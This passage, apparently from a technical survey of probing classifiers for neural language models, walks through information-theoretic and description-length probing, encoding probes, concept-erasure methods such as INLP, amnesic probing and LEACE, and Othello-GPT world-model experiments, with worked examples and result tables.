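The same is true of an untrained network, as long as its random weights give different sentences different hidden states. From this point of view, Zhang and Bowman's result is unsurprising, because trained and untrained networks that preserve the whole sentence would score the same with unlimited data and a perfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for grammar in hidden states is pointless because we know the answer in advance.

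Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with two baselines that ignore context. One was fastText, which supplies a ready-made vector for each word. The other gave each word a vector that started out random and was trained along with the probe. The table shows the best probe's loss, in bits per word, for parts of speech in four of their eleven languages.

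| Language | BERT | fastText vectors | Vectors learned with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In theory, BERT's loss can't be higher than fastText's, because one can work out the word from BERT's hidden state and then look up its fastText vector. Yet it was higher in Basque and Turkish, and BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. The last two columns differ even more from the theory. A fastText vector can't contain more information than the word's identity, but it gave a much lower loss than learned vectors in all eleven languages. One likely reason is that, with learned vectors, the probe had learned nothing about words missing from its training data, while fastText gives similar vectors to similar words. These losses therefore depend at least as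 much on how easily a probe can learn from limited data as on how much information is present.

BERT did beat fastText in every language at predicting the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, which depends more on context. The largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label's entropy.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define "easier" properly. Even if unlimited computation could recover a property, how easy it is to extract still matters, because a network's later layers have only a few steps in which to use what the earlier ones computed.

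Xu and colleagues had proposed such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They replace the perfect reader with the best reader in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)$ is the lowest average loss any probe in the family can reach with the hidden state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest without it.

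Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label says whether they differ. The mutual information between the hidden state and the label is 1 bit. The best a linear probe can do is give each label a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer adds a third entry that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, a linear probe can extract the whole bit. The layer adds no information about the label, but it makes the existing information usable by a linear probe. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use this distinction between mutual and usable information to explain how training can improve a language model's answers to mathematical problems when each answer already follows from the question.

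This gives restricted probes a purpose that the mutual-information argument doesn't undermine. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, tests whether a particular simple function can recover the syntax tree. But the amount of usable information in a hidden state is defined only relative to a family of probes, so it can differ between linear probes and small nonlinear ones.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) limit the reader in another way, by giving it certain prior beliefs and a finite amount of data. Their version of mutual information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so processing a sentence can increase what a reader learns from it. This fits the comparison between fastText and learned vectors much better than the original theory.

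Measuring usable information still doesn't show how much a hidden state adds to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. Researchers often estimate this by subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, but the difference can be misleading. Suppose a probe has a loss of 0.4 bits when given only the word, 0.4 bits when given only the hidden state, and 0.1 bits when given both. The difference between the first two is zero, even though the hidden state supplies information about context that the word lacks, because the hidden state has also lost information about the word.

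In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe the baseline $B$ in both cases and measure the improvement from adding the hidden state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R).$$

In the example, this is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 bits. The method directly handles cases like ELMo's second layer, where Hewitt and Liang could only infer from a control task that the probe relied less on the word.

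### Are the two criteria the same?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile Hewitt and Liang with Pimentel and colleagues. They rewrote a probe's loss as

$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

Zhu and Rudzicz consider Hewitt and Liang's distinction valid after all, since a probe can have a low loss either because the hidden states are informative or because the probe fits them well. They compare two ways of correcting for the second possibility. Hewitt and Liang randomize the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues replace the hidden state with something less informative. Measured in terms of loss, each method gives the mutual information plus an error. In both cases the error is, up to a constant, the difference between how badly the probe fits the real task and how badly it fits the control. They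 conclude that the two criteria are equivalent as long as the randomization is good.

Their experiments give this much weaker support than they claim. They trained probes with over 10,000 different settings and ranked the settings by each criterion. They report that the rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations are 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They justify their claim by pointing out that accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion were no more closely correlated (0.06 to 0.18). But this means that accuracy and loss rank probes very differently, which is a reason to worry about both criteria.

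The algebra also has a practical limit, because the error is small only if the probe fits the real labels and the control about equally well. Hewitt and Liang look for probes that fit the real labels much better, like the linear probe with 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The two proposals therefore still lead to quite different choices of probe, since Hewitt and Liang's favours simple probes and the other favours the strongest available.

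### Description length

Zhang and Bowman had exposed the weakness of the untrained network by training the probe on less data, and Hewitt and Liang had exposed memorization by making the probe smaller. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combined these ideas in a measure of both how well a probe performs and how much effort is needed to reach that performance.

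They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability $p$, Alice can send that label in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is almost zero when $p$ is close to 1. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

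The online code handles this without sending the probe itself. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights and how to train it. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to send the next block.
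4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, each time training on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has all $n$ labels.

If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j).$$

A probe that learns quickly needs few bits to encode the labels in the later blocks, so the total is small. The total is larger if the probe needs most of the data before it predicts well, because it has already used many bits on the earlier blocks.

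For example, suppose 16 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Without a probe, this would take 16 bits. One set of labels follows a simple pattern in the hidden states, and the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after 4 examples and 0.95 after 8. The other set gives each word a random label, so the probe can only guess the label of a new word. In this set, the second block contains only new words, and half the words in the third block have appeared before.

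| Block | Simple pattern | Bits | Random label for each word | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–4 | No probe yet | 4.0 | No probe yet | 4.0 |
| Labels 5–8 | 4 at probability 0.8 | 1.3 | 4 at probability 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Labels 9–16 | 8 at probability 0.95 | 0.6 | 4 at 0.95 and 4 at 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 5.9 | | 12.3 |

By the end, the probe has been trained on every word. If the test data contain only these words, it could be equally accurate on both sets of labels. However, the random labels took more than twice as many bits to encode.

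Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with 950,028 training words and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending all the labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. The table gives accuracies in percent and code lengths in kilobits.

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
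|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense because a random label depends only on the word, while a real part of speech can also depend on context, which these vectors lack. Code length was still shorter for the real labels, since nouns resemble other nouns and the probe can learn about many words at once. With random labels, it has to learn each word separately. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors, and accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

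Code length also gave a more consistent comparison of the two layers. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one random starting point (97.48% against 97.31%) and on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

A second method, the variational code, includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. Its code lengths were similar to those of the first method. The probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which training reduced to 55 and 35 units for real labels and 272 and 260 for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had searched for a small enough probe by hand, whereas this method sets the size during training.

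Voita and Titov then returned to untrained networks, using tasks from Tenney and colleagues and a copy of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors. On part of speech, the trained first layer was only 2.1 points more accurate than the random one, but its code was much shorter, at 192 kilobits against 294. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so even by this measure the random layer achieved over 60% of the trained layer's saving. On labelling types of phrase, it achieved only 12%. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words apparently helps a lot with identifying parts of speech, but not with recognizing phrases.

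A short code shows that a property is easy to learn from the hidden states, but the hidden states may represent a correlated property instead. The code's length also depends on the probe and training method that Alice and Bob agree on. Even so, description length is a clear improvement on accuracy, and researchers still use it, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

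### Predicting hidden states from properties

All these methods predict a property from the hidden state. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead describe each input by a list of known properties and train a linear model to predict the hidden state from that list. They call this an encoding probe, after a similar method in neuroscience, and they call the usual kind a decoding probe.

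The main example is wav2vec2, a transformer that learns from recorded speech. At the best layer for each task, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone (the individual speech sound) with 70.3%, with all speakers and all phones weighted equally. These scores don't show that the speaker's identity matters more in the hidden states than the sounds being spoken, because the two tasks differ in labels and difficulty, and a high score only shows that the information is available.

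An encoding probe puts both properties on the same scale, the unexplained variance. This is $1 - R^2$, with the squared errors summed over all the entries of the hidden state, so 0 means a perfect prediction. To measure a property's contribution, Shen and colleagues remove it from the list, refit the probe and see how much the unexplained variance rises. Because the other properties stay in the list, the rise includes only the variance that the removed property explains and the others don't.

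Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 3 for vowels and −3 for consonants, and the second is 0.5 for one speaker and −0.5 for another. Vowels and consonants are equally common, as are the two speakers, and the type of sound is independent of the speaker. A decoding probe identifies both properties perfectly. The entries have variances of 9 and 0.25, so removing the speaker from the encoding probe's inputs raises the unexplained fraction of the variance from 0 to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03. Removing the type of sound instead raises it to about 0.97.

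The real results go in the same direction. Phones and acoustic measurements such as pitch contributed more than the speaker's identity in the standard wav2vec2 model and in a version trained further to transcribe speech. The contrast is sharper in a version trained further to recognize speakers. A decoding probe could still identify phones fairly well in its top layers, but removing phones from the encoding probe made almost no difference, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

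These contributions also depend on how many numbers describe each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the contribution of words fell to 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. The number of features can't explain why the speaker contributed so little in the standard model, since the speaker features had about 250 entries, one for each speaker, and there were only 25 acoustic measurements. A property that contributes little to the variance can still be important to the network, because a later layer can give a large weight to a small entry, just as a decoding probe does.

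Shen and colleagues used the same method to separate grammar from word identity in BERT and wav2vec2. Removing either the word vectors or the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance, though removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that the models encode grammatical information beyond what the words explain.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A linear model could predict a word's part of speech from the fastText word vectors only 62.8% of the time. In Zhang and Bowman's newspaper text, choosing each word's most common label was right 89.9% of the time. The labels and texts differ, but the gap suggests that a linear model can learn much less from a word's fastText vector than from the word's identity. The grammatical features could be supplying some of this missing information. They also include the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives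 as part of its input. A stricter test would give every word its own entry in the list and treat position as a separate property.

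## Since 2018: whether the model uses what a probe can read

A property can be easy to read from a hidden state and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, one positive for plural subjects and the other positive for the past tense. If the output layer multiplies the tense entry by zero, a linear probe would still predict tense perfectly, with high selectivity and a short description length, but changing that entry would never change the output. A network uses a property only if changing the property in the hidden state changes the output accordingly.

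A network can also fail to use information that would help it. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined an LSTM that fills in missing endings of Basque words. Even when the LSTM chose the wrong ending, probes trained on its hidden states could recover much of the information it needed. But the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

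### A property that can't help the network

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created training data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. They started from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network choose between the three labels. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on a sample of the same size from the full collection, where tense might help. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and with pairs whose objects were all singular.

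They then probed both sets of networks with the tasks of Conneau and colleagues. These tasks include sentences in both the past and present tense, with both singular and plural nouns. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%. In the last two columns, the network started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones.

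| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, random word vectors | Property held constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probe's score. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors, which already distinguish "walk" from "walked", but the probe found some even without them. So we can't tell from a probe score of 83% whether a network had any reason to use tense.

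The rules for picking out past-tense sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences may have slipped through, but they are unlikely to explain scores this close. Networks trained on ordinary data may still use tense, but the probe's score can't settle this because it would be about the same if they ignored tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether probes can detect random noise in the input. They trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. Probes could predict whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Shrinking the hidden state from 600 entries to 10 made the "c" harder to detect but didn't affect the LSTM's accuracy on its own task, so networks may retain useless information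 mainly when their hidden states are larger than the task requires.

### Correcting a hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues were the first to use probes to change a network's output. They studied a two-layer LSTM language model on sentences where several words separate the subject from the verb. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the verb must agree with "estimate". The test set had 41 such sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. The LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

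Linear probes on the upper layer's memory cell predicted the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the LSTM chose the right form, but only 65% where it chose the wrong one. The gap was already there at the subject, before any other noun could cause confusion. The researchers therefore paused the LSTM right after the subject and corrected its state there. If $z$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and a probe with weights $w$ gives "plural" the probability $p$, the correction is

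$$h' = h + \eta\,(z-p)\,w, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

This correction is one gradient step on the probe's error, taken with respect to the hidden state instead of the probe's weights. In the worked example from the first section, the subject was plural, but the probe, with weights $(1,1)$, gave that a probability of 0.27 from the hidden state $(-2,1)$. The correction moves the state to $(-1.63, 1.37)$ and raises the probability to 0.43, which is still below 0.5, so the probe would still get this sentence wrong.

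After the nudge, the LSTM continued processing the sentence as usual. It now gave the correct verb the higher probability in 85.4% of the original sentences and 75.6% of the nonsense ones, and its predictions of other words hardly changed. In the example above, it had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the nudge, but gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability afterwards.

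The higher accuracy is good evidence that the LSTM uses what the probes read, though it doesn't mean the LSTM got better at grammar, because the researchers supplied the right answer. A change that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to favour the correct verb, and the nudge came several words before the verb, so the LSTM must have carried its effect forward. The same LSTM also shows why a single probe can miss information. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at the positions in between, while probes trained at an in-between position worked at the other in-between positions. The LSTM therefore apparently encodes number in at least two ways.

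### Removing a property by projection

A more general approach is to remove the property and see what the network can no longer do. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for this called iterative nullspace projection, mainly to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race. A linear probe with weights $w$ responds only to the component of the hidden state in the direction of $w$. Subtracting that component leaves the probe with nothing to read:

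$$Ph = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad P = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, because $w\cdot Ph = w\cdot h - w\cdot h = 0$. For a property with more than two values, the projection removes the directions of all the probe's rows of weights at once. But a new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the procedure is a loop:

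1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project its directions out of all the hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

For the probe with weights $(1,1)$, the projection is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and it changes the four hidden states from the first section as follows.

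| Hidden state | Subject | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | plural | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 2) | plural | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, 0) | singular | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, −2) | singular | (1, −1) |

The old probe now gives every sentence a score of 0. A new probe can still get three of the four right by labelling only $(1,-1)$ as singular. A second round removes the one remaining direction, which turns every hidden state into $(0,0)$ and destroys everything else they contained. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of directions, so more rounds can be run before none are left, but each round still removes something.

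Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on word vectors to remove the difference between typically male and typically female words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. The initial 100% was expected, since they had chosen the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he". A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the method had removed only what linear classifiers can find.

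### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer of the 12-layer version, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT was right 94% of the time before the removal.

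Removing any directions can hurt performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives percentages for the six properties they tested.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Right words, random directions removed | Right words, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to the parent word | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
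| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of a named thing | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Whether a phrase ends here | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The last two rows give the best evidence that a model doesn't always use what a probe can read. Probes predicted phrase boundaries about 25 points better than guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundaries didn't hurt word prediction. Removing the 12 parts of speech, however, lowered word prediction by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5.

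Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction. The table gives little support for this, because the method had to remove 738 of the 768 directions to hide these relations, and removing 738 random directions harmed word prediction almost as much.

"Amnesic Probing" reports that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (the rank correlation is about 0.09). However, the comparison covers only six properties, and the result depends on how one measures the probe's success. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, at 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. If we rank the properties by the probe's gain over that baseline, the correlation with the drop in word prediction rises to 0.77. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the method removed far more directions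 for some properties than for others. Phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than either correlation. A probe can decode them, but removing them doesn't make word prediction worse, and one such case is enough to show that a decodable property can be irrelevant to the output.

Elazar and colleagues also examined BERT's errors after removing information about part of speech from its hidden states. They hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example "of" with "say". General damage to the hidden states would be unlikely to cause this particular confusion.

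They also removed properties from one layer at a time, which tests Tenney and colleagues' claim that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers. When BERT could see the word, removing part of speech did the most damage in layer 11 of 12. When it couldn't, removal did the most damage in the third and last layers. Tenney and colleagues had measured where a probe can read the property most easily, which isn't necessarily where later computations depend on it.

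### Removing less with LEACE

Repeated projection removes many directions, and any of them could contain other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection can hide gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds. This projection removes the direction between the average vectors of the two gender groups, and disturbs the similarities between other words less than repeated projection does.

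*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are what matters. It proves that if every class has the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores its input, and that the converse also holds. The loss can be any function that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as the usual one for training probes. The first direction follows from convexity, because a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's average hidden state. If all the classes share that average, the classifier can do no better than if every input were identical.

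To satisfy this condition with the smallest possible change, LEACE (short for "least-squares concept erasure") uses a formula that doesn't require training any probes. For a property with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula becomes

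$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

It shifts each hidden state along $\delta$ by an amount that also depends on the state's other components. Of the linear maps (with an added constant) that equalize the class averages, it changes the hidden states least, as measured by average squared distance.

The guarantee covers average loss but not every measure of a classifier's performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can be above chance even when a probe's average score is the same for both classes. Suppose a probe's scores are 1, 1 and −2 for three plural subjects and 0 for every singular one. Both averages are 0, but a random plural subject outscores a random singular one two thirds of the time.

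*LEACE* also repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but probes could still do better than guessing the most common label. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and hid part of speech completely from linear classifiers. With LEACE, word prediction hardly suffered until layer 8, and the largest drop was in layer 11. With iterative projection, the largest drop was in layer 6, which may reflect the number of dimensions removed. Elazar and colleagues had also identified layer 11, but only after comparing each drop with the drop from removing random dimensions.

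Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from restoring the removed information. They removed part-of-speech information this way from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA-30B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing random directions had no effect. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57.

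This is strong evidence that the models depend on the directions that LEACE removed, but the effect is suspiciously large. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without any context, would give a loss of 2.66 on Pythia's text, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least as well. Some of the damage must therefore have another cause, perhaps that later layers receive hidden states unlike any they received in training. The damage also depends heavily on the removal method. An older method that also hides the property from linear classifiers raised the loss of LLaMA-7B to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE.

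### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) identified a more basic problem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A probe may rely on features that only correlate with the property, in which case projecting out the probe's directions also removes those features. They proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

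The reason is that probe training favours a large distance, or margin, between the dividing line and the nearest examples. In the table below, a network answers "yes" when the first entry of its hidden state is positive. It ignores the second entry, which encodes the property we want to remove.

| Hidden state | Network's answer | Property | After one projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
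| (1, 1) | yes | present | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 3) | no | present | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | no | absent | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, −3) | yes | absent | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |

A probe that reads only the second entry, with weights $(0,1)$, gets all four right with a margin of 1. Weights of $(1,1)$ also get all four right, with a margin of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, so training favors them. But projecting out $(1,1)$ sets the first entry to zero in two of the four hidden states, where the network can then only guess. Someone who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had used the property. The projection also doesn't remove the property completely, because the other two states still reveal it.

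LEACE solves the problem in this example by making the states with and without the property indistinguishable while leaving the first entry alone. This works because the network's answer is unrelated to the property across the four examples, so the two class averages differ only in the second entry. If "yes" were more common when the property is present, the averages would differ in the first entry too, and LEACE would have to change it. LEACE can prevent damage caused by how a probe is trained, but not damage caused by a real correlation in the data.

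Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on real text. They trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of a property, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied iterative projection to remove it. One classifier judged whether two MultiNLI sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. Stopping after fewer rounds can also do harm, because the first rounds can mix the property into the features a classifier uses and make it depend on the property more than before.

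Removing random directions doesn't control for this, since it is unlikely to remove the correlated features. Elazar and colleagues used a second control that helps more. After removing a property, they gave the true label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If the removal had also destroyed other useful information, the label alone shouldn't have been enough to restore accuracy. Accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. Retraining with extra inputs can improve accuracy by itself, but in a comparison they ran it added only 3 to 4 points, far too little to explain the recovery for part of speech.

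### When a property survives its removal

If removing a property has no effect, the network may not use it, or the removal may have failed. Linear methods leave nonlinear traces, such as those that let a classifier reach 85.0% on Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors. In the earlier example of usable information, where the label indicates whether two random entries differ, the average state is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both labels. LEACE would therefore change nothing, but the next layer of a transformer could easily compute the label.

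*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such traces using the gradients of a nonlinear probe, which point in different directions for different inputs. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the hidden state, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

Later layers can also make a removed property readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers may have reconstructed the property from nonlinear traces or from related information, such as the identity of the words. They may also have used a second copy in BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of the text, because the researchers didn't apply the projection to those tokens. In such cases, a small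 effect on the output is weak evidence about whether the network uses the property.

Removing a property can also work across a whole dataset but fail within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses, so they sometimes trained each round's probe on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes between hiding a property overall and hiding it within each class of the network's task.

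These problems are less serious for the phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed the boundaries from the last layer, where only the output layer remained. They treated the output layer as a single matrix of weights, with no further layers after it that could use nonlinear traces of the boundaries or restore them. The experiment is good evidence that this final step doesn't need phrase boundaries, but earlier layers may well have used them. When the word was hidden, removing boundaries from the middle layers slightly reduced accuracy.

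### What it takes to represent a property

Researchers often say that a network "represents" part of speech or tense when a probe can predict it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues for a stricter use of the word and proposes three criteria that researchers can test with probes:

- **Information:** the hidden states carry information about the property.
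- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the hidden states can be wrong about the property.

An ordinary probe, with suitable baselines, tests only the first criterion. Ravichander and colleagues' networks met it for tense even when tense was useless for their task. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can carry a lot of information about something without any state whose role is to stand for it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information.

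Removal experiments test the second criterion. If performance falls by more than it does in the controls, the network probably uses the property or something closely correlated with it.

The third criterion is that when a hidden state misrepresents a property, the error should help explain the network's mistake, just as a false fire alarm set off by steam explains why people leave a building that isn't on fire. Removing the property can't test this, because it leaves the hidden state with no value for the property instead of a wrong one. A better test is to change the value and see whether the output changes to match.

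*Under the Hood* comes close to such a test. When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, probes often read the wrong grammatical number from its state, and pushing the state towards the right number often corrected the verb. Pushing correct states towards the wrong number would complete the test, since the LSTM should then make new errors. From 2022, researchers made this kind of change in networks trained on the board game Othello. They edited the hidden state to change a square on the board it represented, then checked whether the predicted moves fit the altered board.

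*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information criterion and a similar one for use, but rejects the third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself, so we don't need the possibility of error to diagnose whether something is a representation. The disagreement has little effect on which experiments are worth doing. If changing a value makes the network's output change to match, that is better evidence of use than a fall in performance, because general damage can easily cause a fall but is unlikely to produce the output that fits the new value.

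## Since 2022: reading a game board, a map or a hidden process from next-token predictors

A language model is trained only to predict the next token. It could do this by learning which tokens tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the situation that produced the sequence and predicting from that. Many researchers call such an internal record a "world model".

It is hard to test whether a next-token predictor represents the situation behind ordinary text, because nobody can write down that situation completely. In a board game, a short program can compute the exact position after every move, and a probe can be trained to predict that position from the network's hidden states.

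### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of many other discs, which can change several times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-entry hidden states on lists of Othello moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, such as C4, that name a square. The network, which they called Othello-GPT, never received the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. Its token vectors started out random, so they didn't encode that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million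 games of random legal moves.

On new games, the version trained on random games gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The championship version did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29%. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded games opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

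They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the hidden state after the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rates, in percent, at the best layer for each probe.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

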